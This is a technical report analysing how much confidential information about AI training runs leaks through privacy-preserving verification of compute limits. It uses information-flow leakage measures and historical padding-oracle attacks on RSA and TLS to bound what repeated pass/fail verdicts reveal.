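# How much confidential information leaks from privacy-preserving verification of AI training

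## What training verification tries to keep secret

Verification of AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it produced a model, such as how much computation the training run took, what data went in, or how the finished model scored on a test. Privacy-preserving verification is an attempt to do this without giving the inspector the model, the code or the data. The inspector still receives an answer, a proof or a log entry, or at the very least sees how long the answer takes to arrive, and each of these can reveal information about the run.

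Such claims already matter in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes about 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) points out that this threshold relies on the developer's own report. Rival states would probably want more than a self-report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, and that any check must also protect models, data and code from theft.

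The prover is the party whose training run is being checked, usually an AI developer or its government. The verifier is the party that wants the prover's claim about the run checked, and an inspector is anyone who acts for the verifier. The verdict is the permitted result of a check, usually pass or fail. The running example in this report is the claim that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would pass. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) uses a limit of this kind as its example of training verification, as opposed to checks that chips run only approved models.

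This example may be too simple for a real treaty. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that total FLOP alone would not be enough to catch covert AI development, and wants evidence about every individual workload. This more detailed evidence could reveal more secrets.

### Who distrusts whom

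Cankaya assumes the hardest case on both sides. The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, and it wants to break the agreement without being noticed. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to use the inspection to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Both have the best offensive hackers in the world. The problem is tractable only because both also want to stay hidden. A covert attacker loses if a single attempt is discovered, so it can't keep trying the way an open attacker could. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also plan for well-resourced states, and add that many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic regulation, where the opponents are presumably weaker.

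A check can therefore fail by accepting a false claim or by leaking a secret. A check is sound if it rejects false claims with high probability, which rarely requires examining every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which does not depend on the size of the training run. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks catch a 1% rate of false records about 95% of the time, and 3,000 checks do the same for a rate of 0.1%.

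### Three ways to check without looking

The most direct method is to re-run part of the training. Training consists of many small updates, each of which uses the current weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a batch of data to compute new weights. If the prover saves the weights at intervals, a verifier can start from one saved checkpoint, repeat the steps that followed and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol along these lines. The prover hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier runs quick statistical tests on every segment and repeats only a few, using as little as 1.3% of the original computation. The protocol offers no privacy, because Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier would keep the secrets safe and left confidentiality to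 future work.

Later designs still re-run the work, but in a place that neither side can take anything out of. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data centre, which every party believes will not leak the workloads inside it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), data centres could be verified using roughly this kind of facility within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Chips add numbers in varying order and round as they go, so an honest repeat can differ slightly from the original. Choi and colleagues tolerate small differences, but Cankaya wants exact matches. For a finished model, this means the prover must log the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch sizes and how it split the work across chips. These details are also trade secrets, and they go into the facility too.

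An enclave, or trusted execution environment, uses hardware isolation to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Both sides approve a checking program in advance, the prover loads its records into the enclave, and only the answer comes out. The verifier knows the right program ran from an attestation, a signed hardware report of which code runs on which device. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists several common chip families that support attestation. The method shifts trust to the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that May, adds that current enclaves generally do not suit training at the largest scale and give limited protection against someone with physical access.

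A zero-knowledge proof needs neither the trusted room nor the trusted chip. It proves that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond the statement and its public inputs. The prover expresses the check as a circuit, which is a fixed arithmetic description of the computation, runs the circuit on its secret records, and sends the verifier a short file that the verifier can test on its own. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update step was correct from proofs of a single property, such as that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose.

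The obstacle has been computational overhead, which Baker and colleagues put at roughly 500,000 times the training itself, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who think the figure applies to older techniques. In their own design, the prover commits to its intermediate results during training and proves only the steps that an auditor picks. They estimate that this would add 2–10% overhead on the training side and that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months. The system does not exist yet, and their preprint lists thirteen open problems still to be solved. The AViD summary similarly reports that many approaches across the field are not ready for use at scale.

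### One check, from records to verdict

Sampling only works if the prover cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked. A commitment prevents such rewriting by fixing a record without revealing it. It is a short value, usually a salted hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The salt is a random string, typically 128 bits or more, that is hashed together with the file. It stops an outsider from guessing the file's contents and checking each guess against the hash, because each guess would also need the right salt and there are too many possible salts to try.

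Cankaya describes, step by step, how such a system handles one request to a finished model. The same steps apply to training, but the monitored zone may have to grow to the whole cluster, or else the monitoring devices have to read the very fast links between chips. A check adapted to the 10^26 limit runs as follows.

1. During the run, network taps (devices that copy traffic off a cable) hash whatever enters and leaves the monitored servers. The hashes reach the verifier, and with them, unavoidably, the fact that a certain number of hashes arrived. The prover recomputes them all from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the taps send nothing else, and a gateway under its control releases them in batches or at random moments to blur the timing.
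2. The prover keeps the underlying records and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes stands for. The detailed manifest stays private. The prover may publish a coarse one, so that the verifier can aim its questions, and in that case the labels reach the verifier as well.
3. Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into an evaluation environment, a small cluster inside the prover's building with no connection to the outside except a few controlled links. At this point information flows the other way, since the prover sees what the verifier chose to examine.
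4. The prover feeds in the records behind those hashes. At least three machines (one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, one from a third party) compare the records with the hashes and repeat the sampled steps. The predicate, the program that takes the prover's secret records and returns the verdict, then adds up the operations in all the declared steps and compares the total with 10^26. Nothing should reach the verifier here.
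5. The machines compare verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict comes out, and the silence itself reaches the verifier. A malicious machine could stage a fault to send one bit this way, so the two sides agree in advance on how many faults they will put up with.
6. If the machines agree, the verdict goes to both sides. When all is well it can consist of the challenged hashes and nothing more. When something is wrong it may also point to the hashes of the suspect records.

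The list describes a check that goes smoothly. A mismatch might come from cheating or from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information until they can tell which it was. The paper doesn't specify what the verifier would see during this procedure, and it could be far more than a verdict.

Re-running also cannot detect training that the prover never declared. The six steps test only the declared run, so a prover could keep that run under the limit and train the rest elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate half of the problem. For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which the site keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the site then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted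 for to allow a violation. Checking one training run therefore also involves the records of all the site's other computing.

### The secrets and their sizes

The secrets differ in size by a factor of more than a trillion. The table gives rough sizes, calculated from the assumptions in the last column, not measured from any company's files.

| Secret | Rough size in bits | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
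| Training data | 1.6 × 10^14 | ten trillion tokens (word fragments) at 16 bits each, uncompressed |
| Weights of a very large model | 8 × 10^12 | one trillion parameters at 8 bits each |
| Weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 × 10^12 | 810 gigabytes, at 16 bits per parameter |
| Training code | 10^7 to 10^8 | a few megabytes of text |
| Encryption key for a stored copy of the weights | 256 | a common key length |
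| Architecture description | tens to thousands | see below |
| Total compute, to two digits | about 9 | one of 360 values between 10^24 and 10^28 |
| A training trick | 1 to a few hundred | from "they do this" to a short recipe |

The architecture row looks surprisingly small because the layers of a large model mostly repeat and a competent rival already knows the usual options. The private training specification in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues might run to many pages, since it lists every operation in every layer with its dimensions, the number format, the pattern of communication between chips, the batch size and the random seeds. But the main choices can be described in far less space. Specifying a depth of up to 256 layers takes 8 bits, a width that is a multiple of 128 up to 32,768 takes another 8, and a number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) up to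 256 takes 8 more. Two more choices among four options each, such as the activation function and the number format, bring the total to 28 bits. This leaves out many details, but it may be most of what the rival wanted to know.

Slowing a channel down protects the weights very well but does almost nothing to protect a small secret. At a thousand bits per second, leaking the trillion-parameter weights would take about 250 years, while a thousand-bit architecture description would take one second. At one bit per day, the most a daily pass/fail answer could carry, the weights would take about 22 billion years, but the 28-bit sketch would take only four weeks.

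Cankaya's security requirements follow the same divide. On the prover's main servers, the concern is that the prover could smuggle data past the taps, and Cankaya considers it far more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. In the evaluation environment, machines under the verifier's control handle the prover's plaintext, and Cankaya warns that even "single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential."

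Leaking a short secret can also expose a long one. Anyone who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the 256-bit key to read them, which is a good argument for Cankaya's rule that confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The size of a secret is also a poor guide to its value. Stolen weights give a thief a finished model the same day, while someone who steals a training trick still has to do all the training. But a rival with its own large cluster could plausibly gain more from the trick, because it would improve every later model as well.

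### The verdict and nothing else

Ideally, verification is zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only the verdict. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge method covers all computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge, a physical experiment or the web. Such a method is possible if the source signs each of its answers. The result does not affect the running example, because checking a compute limit needs no outside judge. It could well apply to a rule that the training data contain nothing hazardous, if a person has to decide what counts as hazardous.

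Even where the ideal is achievable, some information leaks because the verdict depends on the secret. Suppose a rival government thought it equally likely that the run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP or 3 × 10^26. A pass rules out the larger figure, so the rival learns that the run took 5 × 10^25. If the rival had already been nearly certain of a pass, it would have learned almost nothing. A single pass/fail answer carries at most one bit, but the compute figure in the table is only nine bits, and verifiers will ask more than once.

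The ideal also depends on what the parties put in the statement, since a zero-knowledge proof does not hide its public inputs. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for large language models, the public inputs include the declared architecture, so even a flawless proof reveals it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the architecture private and publish only its hash. They acknowledge that an auditor could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, but reply that regulators already receive both. A rival government that does not receive this information would learn 8 of the 28 bits in the sketch from the number of layers alone. Their design also publishes a running total of FLOP with each step proof.

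## Measuring leakage in bits

How much a rival learns from a pass or a fail depends on what it expected beforehand. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much it learns. *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) is a long textbook on the field, but the part most relevant to verification is short.

The field describes any check as a channel, a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each cell holds the probability that its row's secret produces its column's output. The observer knows the table and starts with a prior, a probability for each possible secret.

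A deterministic check always gives the same output for the same secret, so it sorts the secrets into groups, one for each output. The observer learns only which group the secret belongs to. The check against the 10^26 limit has two groups, runs below the limit and runs at or above it.

### Three measures that disagree

The oldest measure uses Shannon entropy. The entropy of a secret X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log2(1/p(x)),

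summed over all its possible values x. This is the average number of bits that an efficient code needs to write the secret down. If all 2^28 versions of the architecture sketch from the previous section are equally likely, its entropy is 28 bits. Shannon leakage is the drop in entropy after the observer sees the output Y:

Shannon leakage = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the outputs. For a deterministic check this works out to the entropy of the output itself, H(Y), which is usually much easier to calculate.

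Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argues that this measure gives poor security guarantees, because the entropy of a secret can be very high even when one of its values is very easy to guess. He proposes to start from the threat itself. The vulnerability V(X) is the chance of guessing the secret in one try, which is simply the probability of its likeliest value. V(X|Y) is the same chance once the observer has seen the output, averaged over the outputs. Then

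min-entropy leakage = log2( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

Ten bits of min-entropy leakage mean that the chance of a correct guess has gone up by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

An example adapted from Smith's paper shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose all versions of the 28-bit sketch are equally likely, and consider two badly designed checks. The all-or-nothing check prints the whole sketch if its last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints an error code. The four-bit check always prints the sketch's last four bits. The Shannon leakage of the all-or-nothing check is 7/8 · log2(8/7) + 1/8 · 28, or about 3.67 bits, so it seems slightly safer than the four-bit check, which leaks 4 bits. But a rival who sees the all-or-nothing check's output can identify the entire architecture one time in eight, compared with one time in 16.8 million after the four-bit check.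 Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, at about 25 bits for the all-or-nothing check and 4 bits for the four-bit check.

Shannon entropy gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses a rival needs, and after the all-or-nothing check that average is over 100 million. But the high average is little reassurance, because one time in eight the rival needs only one guess.

Min-entropy leakage can also give the same score to different threats. A 25-bit check that always prints everything except the last three bits leaves the rival with a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret, so it leaks 25 bits, just as the all-or-nothing check does. Smith concedes that the threats differ. If the rival can try several guesses, the 25-bit check is worse, because eight guesses are certain to succeed. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing check may be worse, because the rival always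 knows whether it has the answer.

The third measure, g-leakage, lets the analyst choose what counts as success. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, set it out as follows. The observer picks an action w, and a gain function g(w, x) gives the payoff, from 0 to 1, if the secret turns out to be x. The best expected gain before the check is

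V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) · g(w, x).

V_g(X|Y) is the best expected gain after the check, again averaged over outputs, and

g-leakage = log2( V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) ).

If the observer gains 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. If the observer may instead name eight candidates and gains 1 when the secret is among them, the 25-bit check still leaks 25 bits, but the all-or-nothing check leaks 22.

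Wrong guesses can also carry a penalty. Suppose a rival gains 1 by starting a training run on the right architecture, loses 1 by starting it on a wrong one, and may do nothing. It does nothing without a check. It also does nothing after the 25-bit check, because seven of the eight remaining candidates are wrong, so a run would have a negative expected gain. After the all-or-nothing check, it acts only when it has seen the whole sketch, for an expected gain of 1/8. The expected gain without a check is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The table instead gives the difference between the gains, which Alvim and colleagues call additive leakage.

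| Check | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | g-leakage with eight tries (bits) | Added gain if wrong guesses cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 3.67 | 25 | 22 | 0.125 |
| Four bits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 bits | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The check that looks safest by Shannon leakage is the only one that gives a cautious rival anything.

### Why a check with m outputs leaks at most log2 m bits

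Fortunately, one upper limit covers all three measures in bits, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a check has m possible outputs. For each output y, the observer makes the best guess it can, and the probability that y occurs and the guess is right is the largest value of p(x) · p(y|x). No probability exceeds 1, so this is never more than the largest p(x), which is V(X). Adding up over the m outputs gives

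V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) · p(y|x) ≤ Σ_y max_x p(x) = m · V(X).

Dividing by V(X) and taking the logarithm shows that min-entropy leakage is at most log2 m. The same steps work for any non-negative gain function, since each output again contributes at most V_g(X). The Shannon leakage of a deterministic check is exactly the entropy of its output, which is at most log2 m when the output has m possible values.

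The inequality for guesses and gains doesn't require the check to be deterministic, so it also covers checks that add noise. Smith shows that min-entropy leakage is exactly log2 m when the check is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely. This makes log2 m the capacity of a deterministic check, which is its largest leakage under any prior.

A verifier will ask more than one question, and it can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* represents such a plan as a tree, with a question at each node and a branch for each answer. A tree of k pass/fail questions has at most 2^k endpoints. Under a given plan, the answers also determine which questions the verifier asked, so the whole exchange is equivalent to one deterministic check with at most 2^k outputs. It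 therefore leaks at most k bits and multiplies the average chance of a correct guess by at most 2^k. Choosing questions at random doesn't help the verifier, because that is equivalent to picking a fixed plan at random, and the limit holds for every fixed plan. Smith's talk *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (2012) presents more general bounds for adaptive sequences, repeated independent runs, and channels that feed into one another.

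Choosing each question based on earlier answers mostly reduces the number of questions a verifier needs. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a verifier with unlimited questions can learn the same amount whether or not it adapts them. If it has to submit all its questions in advance, it may need more, but at most n times as many, where n is the number of different questions available.

The kind of question matters much more. Suppose the 360 possible values of the total compute figure are equally likely. A verifier might ask whether the figure equals a particular value, or whether it lies above some threshold. By Smith's measure, a single question of either kind leaks exactly 1 bit. Eight questions about exact values have only nine possible outcomes, which gives the verifier a 9/360, or 2.5%, chance of naming the figure. Eight well-chosen threshold questions have 256 possible outcomes, which raises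 that chance to 71%. Adding up the limits for single questions therefore gives a safe ceiling on total leakage, but the actual total can be much lower.

### Three worked numbers

Consider a check that 99% of runs would pass. Its Shannon leakage is

0.99 · log2(1/0.99) + 0.01 · log2(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits.

Min-entropy leakage is still limited to 1 bit, and the same check can reach that limit. Suppose there are 100 equally likely compute figures and only one of them breaks the rule. Before the check, a rival guesses the figure correctly 1% of the time. A pass leaves 99 candidates and a fail leaves one, so the average chance of a correct guess after the check is 0.99 · (1/99) + 0.01 · 1, or 2%. The chance has doubled, which is exactly 1 bit of leakage.

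The factor of 2^k holds only on average over the answers. In this example, a fail raises the rival's chance from 1% to 100%. One could instead limit how much any single answer leaks, but Smith points out that by such a measure an ordinary password checker is no better than a program that prints the password, since both have a possible output that reveals the password.

Now suppose the verifier gets a thousand verdicts and a failure has no consequences. The verdicts can leak at most 1,000 bits. If every verdict had a 99% chance of passing, the Shannon leakage would be at most 81 bits, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because a verifier that wants to learn as much as possible will pick questions with roughly even odds. Both figures are well above the 28 bits of the sketch.

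Suppose instead that the checks stop for good at the third failure. Most of the 2^1,000 possible lists of answers can then no longer occur. What remains is

- 1 list with no failures,
- 1,000 lists with one failure, which could fall at any position,
- 499,500 lists with two failures, one for each pair of positions,
- 166,167,000 lists that end at a third failure, one for each set of three positions.

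The total is 166,667,501 possible transcripts, and its base-2 logarithm is 27.3. Stopping at the third failure therefore lowers the limit from 1,000 bits to 27.3, while a prover that always passes still gets every question. Stopping at the second failure would lower it to 18.9 bits, and stopping at the first to 10.0. Stricter rules also end the checks sooner for an honest prover with unreliable equipment. If 1% of honest checks fail because of random faults, the third failure comes after 300 checks on average.

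A limit of 27.3 bits hardly protects a 28-bit secret. The sketch has 268,435,456 possible versions, so 166,667,501 transcripts could in principle raise the chance of a correct guess to 62%. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a limit about ten bits smaller than the secret.

### What these limits assume

The number m must count every outcome the observer can tell apart. In Cankaya's system, silence is a third possible output, which raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58 bits per check. If a failing verdict identifies one of 300 sampled records as suspect, there are 301 possible outputs even without counting silence, and the limit is 8.2 bits. If it can identify any combination of those records, the limit is 300 bits. An observer who can also distinguish 60 arrival times for the answer gains up to another 5.9 bits.

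The limits cap the factor by which the rival's chance of guessing correctly improves, so its final chance also depends on what it knew beforehand. A rival with good engineers would probably not consider all 2^28 architectures equally likely. If it already gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand, ten more bits could be enough to identify it.

This makes it risky to rely on leakage calculated for one assumed prior. Alvim and colleagues give the example of an imperfect cancer test. One person in 125 has cancer, and the test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 7% of those who don't. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which the patient would want to know. Yet the min-entropy leakage is zero, because "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result. The test's capacity, which doesn't depend on the prior, is 0.87 bits.

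Prior knowledge includes links between one secret and another. A rival who knows how a company usually matches its data to its compute will learn something about the data from a verdict about compute. Alvim and colleagues prove that such indirect leakage can't exceed the capacity of the check, no matter what correlations someone discovers later. This guarantee is valuable because nobody could list all the correlations in advance.

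The 2^k guarantee covers only observers whose beliefs match the true odds. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) describes an attacker who believes, on an informant's word, that a password is A. The password is actually C, and the only other option is B. After the checker rejects A, the attacker thinks B and C are equally likely. The attacker's real chance of success rises from zero to one half, and no factor of 2^k describes a rise from zero. A badly misinformed rival can therefore gain more from one answer than the guarantee allows, though it only catches up with what a better-informed rival already knew.

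The formulas assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, so by this count it could leak up to 256 bits, even though nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the file. Smith thinks combining this way of counting with cryptographic methods would be valuable but challenging. For now, it seems sensible to count bits for verdicts and rely on cryptographic arguments for hashes and proofs.

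### Some bits are worth more than others

The main objection to measuring leakage in bits is that leaks of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider (2014), in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, imagine a bank record with a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit telephone number. Leaking either counts as the same number of bits, but the telephone number is already public. They also note that a home address takes 129 bits to store as a house number, street and postcode but 69 as GPS coordinates, although both identify the same place. Similarly, 28 bits leaked from a training run could be the architecture sketch or part of a random seed that is of no use to anyone else.

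The standard reply is to use g-leakage, with a gain function chosen to reflect how much each secret matters. This works for the sketch and the seed. Suppose the secret consists of a 28-bit sketch and a 28-bit seed, with all combinations equally likely. A check that reveals either one has a min-entropy leakage of 28 bits. If the gain function rewards only a correct guess of the sketch, a check that reveals the sketch still leaks 28 bits, but one that reveals the seed leaks none.

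But g-leakage can also be the same for two leaks that differ greatly in harm. Alvim and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 random ten-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is a harmless leak of 10 bits. For an attacker who would be happy with any one user's password, the chance of success rises from 2^−10 to 1, which is also a leak of 10 bits, but a disastrous one. Changing the gain function doesn't change the result because g-leakage depends only on the ratio of the gains before and after the leak. The difference in gain distinguishes the two cases, since it is practically zero for the whole database and 0.999 for a single password. But differences alone can mislead too, and Alvim and colleagues suggest that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

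Someone also has to choose the gain function. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider say that this is often difficult, and that g-leakage doesn't suit an attacker who refuses to take any risk. They prefer to assign a worth to each part of the secret and each combination of parts. Their scheme can express that an encrypted file and its key are worth far more together than separately, or that a public encryption key is worth less than the private key because deriving the private key from it takes computing effort. The owner of the secrets still has to supply the values. *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* (2020), a chapter of the field's textbook, says that the right gain function depends on the circumstances and may change with the adversary.

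This is awkward in a negotiation between rivals, because a prover that lists what its secrets are worth shows the verifier which ones to look for. The list might also go out of date, for instance if a minor detail of the training code turns out to matter for the next generation of models.

The proof above avoids this problem because its limit of log2 m holds for every gain function. The two sides need to agree only on a number of bits, and the prover can work out privately how much harm that much leakage could do. Suppose a rival's best guess today would earn it a trillionth of what the secret is worth. Leaking 27.3 bits could then raise its expected gain to about 1/6,000 of the secret's value, which the prover may find acceptable. If the best guess already earns a thousandth, the same limit offers no protection. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*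 (2022) extends this kind of worst-case reasoning to an adversary who wants to guess some unknown function of the secret rather than the secret itself.

The drawback of this approach is that the prover has to assume the worst case, in which every permitted bit reveals part of the secret it values most, even if the verifier only ever asks about the random seed.

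## What repeated pass/fail answers give away

This worst case has already happened in cryptography. Several times since 1998, researchers have recovered entire secret messages from servers that revealed only whether a message was valid.

The principle is the same as in a guessing game. One player thinks of a number between 1 and 1,000, and the other may ask only whether it is above or below a given value. Asking about the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of the candidates each time, so ten questions are enough. About a thousand such questions would find a number with a thousand binary digits, even though there are far more such numbers than atoms in the visible universe.

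### Whole messages from one-bit replies

Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998), turned this game into an attack on RSA, a widely used encryption method that treats a message as one very large number. The formatting standard of the time required every message to begin with the same two bytes, so the number had to lie in a certain range. A server that received a badly formatted message might reply with an error. RSA lets anyone turn an encrypted number into the encryption of a multiple of it without knowing the number. An attacker who had intercepted a message could therefore send the server encrypted multiples of it, and each one the server accepted narrowed down what the original could be.

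Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about a million (2^20) queries for a 1,024-bit key. In his experiments it took between 300,000 and 2 million. The attack recovered the whole message, which in web traffic was the secret protecting the rest of the session. Hal Finney checked three web servers for him and found that only one leaked no information.

The attack needed about a million replies for a message of only about a thousand bits because nearly all of them were rejections. A random number has only about a one in 360,000 chance of being correctly formatted, so a rejection gives the attacker almost no information. The first three acceptances take about 1.1 million queries by Bleichenbacher's formula. After that, the attacker knows enough to choose multiples that are much more likely to be accepted, and needs only about 11,000 more queries.

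Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (2001) describes an attack that needs far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher's. The standard's designers had adopted OAEP, a new message format, to stop Bleichenbacher's attack, but it added a check during decryption on whether the number was small enough to fit the format. An attacker who could tell a failure of this check from a later failure could halve the range of possible numbers with almost every query. Manger's attack needs about 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key. The first figure is close to the theoretical minimum, because the number has up to 1,016 binary digits and k yes/no answers leak at most k bits.

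Under the standard, programmers were already supposed to use the same error message for both failures. Manger expected many of them to get this wrong anyway, since a misspelt word or an extra full stop would distinguish the two messages. Even if the messages matched, the server's logs might record which check had failed, or one failure might take longer than the other. He pointed out that an attacker could increase this time difference until it was measurable with a wristwatch.

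A secret is even easier to find when an attacker can test its parts separately. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes an attack on a common way of encrypting messages in blocks, where the receiver checks the filler bytes at the end. The attacker tests one possible value of one byte at a time, which takes 128 attempts per byte on average. Questions about exact values were inefficient in the previous section, but here they find the right value of an eight-byte block, out of 2^64 possibilities, in about 1,024 attempts. The architecture sketch can also be split into parts, such as depth, width and attention heads.

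### A known flaw that came back

After Bleichenbacher's paper, the designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, kept the old message format and told servers to respond identically to every bad message. Nineteen years later, for *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) scanned the web's million most popular domains to see whether servers complied. About 2.8% of the domains did not, nor did 27 of the top 100, including Facebook and PayPal, though the researchers call these figures rough estimates. The faulty software came from at least nine vendors and open-source projects. To show that the flaw could be exploited, the researchers signed a message with the private key of Facebook's web certificate.

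Many of these servers did send identical error codes, but they still responded differently to different kinds of bad message. Some sent the error twice for one kind and once for another. Others closed the connection for one kind and left the attacker waiting for another. Facebook installed a fix within a week, but Böck and colleagues could still tell the failures apart by leaving out the last two messages of the exchange, so Facebook had to fix its servers again.

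How much an attacker gains also depends on the details of the check. According to Böck and colleagues, an improved version of the attack needs about 10,000 queries on average against the most revealing servers and 18 million against the least revealing.

Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, later broke several implementations using only decryption times. Developers had assumed that nobody could detect differences of about 100 nanoseconds over a network, but Red Hat's *Marvin Attack* puts the detectable difference at around 0.2 nanoseconds. A verification system that promises uniform error messages would need tests of its actual behaviour, including how long it takes to respond.

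### Which conditions hold for a training run

The attackers relied on a secret that stayed the same, and they could choose their own inputs, picking each query after seeing the previous reply. They also needed to tell different failures apart and to fail repeatedly with little consequence. Training verification could meet all of these conditions or only a few, depending on the design.

The secret stays the same because a finished training run never changes. Cankaya wants the prover to keep its records so that the verifier can examine them again years later with newer software. This makes cheating harder, because a cheater would have to guess which tricks a future program will miss. But it also lets the verifier use all earlier verdicts when writing each new program, which is what an adaptive attack requires.

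The verifier should have much less control over the inputs. If it could add its own records to the sum that the predicate compares with 10^26 FLOP, it could invent 5 × 10^25 FLOP of work and test whether the prover's run stayed below 5 × 10^25. This is roughly what Bleichenbacher did when he multiplied an intercepted message. Commitments prevent this because the predicate accepts only records that match hashes from the time of the run. The verifier can still choose which records to examine, but for this rule the choice gains it nothing, since any part of a run below the limit is also below the limit. Commitments no longer protect the prover if the verifier may write the program freely, because it can then build any question into the code.

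Failures are easy to tell apart in Cankaya's design. A check can end early because the prover's records are missing or don't match their hashes, because the repeated computation gives a different result, or because the machines disagree with one another. With a pass and a confirmed violation, that makes five possible outcomes, so each check can reveal up to 2.3 bits. Applying the lesson from RSA would mean reporting every early ending as "no verdict". But the two sides also need to know whether someone cheated or a machine broke, and a vague error makes that harder to determine. Manger noted the same trade-off in ordinary software, where uninformative errors hide a system's state from developers and support staff as well as from attackers.

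Almost all of Bleichenbacher's million queries were rejected, but under an international agreement, a verifier that produced even a few unexplained failures would probably face an investigation. The number of queries is less of an obstacle, because Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If the system reported each result separately, it would give a million answers in less than a day.

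### Finding the compute figure in ten questions

Total compute is the secret most exposed to this kind of search, because it is a single number that can be compared with a threshold. If the verifier knows only that a run took between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and may set a new threshold for each check, its best strategy is to halve the range of exponents each time, starting at 10^26.5. The table shows this search for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

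| Question | Threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Is the run below it? | Remaining range (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | yes | 1 to 31.6 |
| 2 | 5.62 | yes | 1 to 5.62 |
| 3 | 2.37 | no | 2.37 to 5.62 |
| 4 | 3.65 | no | 3.65 to 5.62 |
| 5 | 4.53 | yes | 3.65 to 4.53 |
| 6 | 4.07 | yes | 3.65 to 4.07 |
| 7 | 3.85 | yes | 3.65 to 3.85 |
| 8 | 3.75 | no | 3.75 to 3.85 |
| 9 | 3.803 | yes | 3.75 to 3.803 |
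| 10 | 3.777 | no | 3.777 to 3.803 |

Ten yes-or-no answers split the original range into 1,024 bands. Since 1000^(1/1024) is about 1.007, the top of each band is about 0.7% above the bottom, so the verifier knows the figure to within 1%.

A single fixed threshold stops the search after the first step. If the verifier may ask only whether the run stayed below 10^26, a pass leaves every value from 10^25 to 10^26 possible, and repeating the question about the same run reveals nothing more. But if the parties later lower the limit to 5 × 10^25 and apply it to old runs, the verifier can ask a second question about each one.

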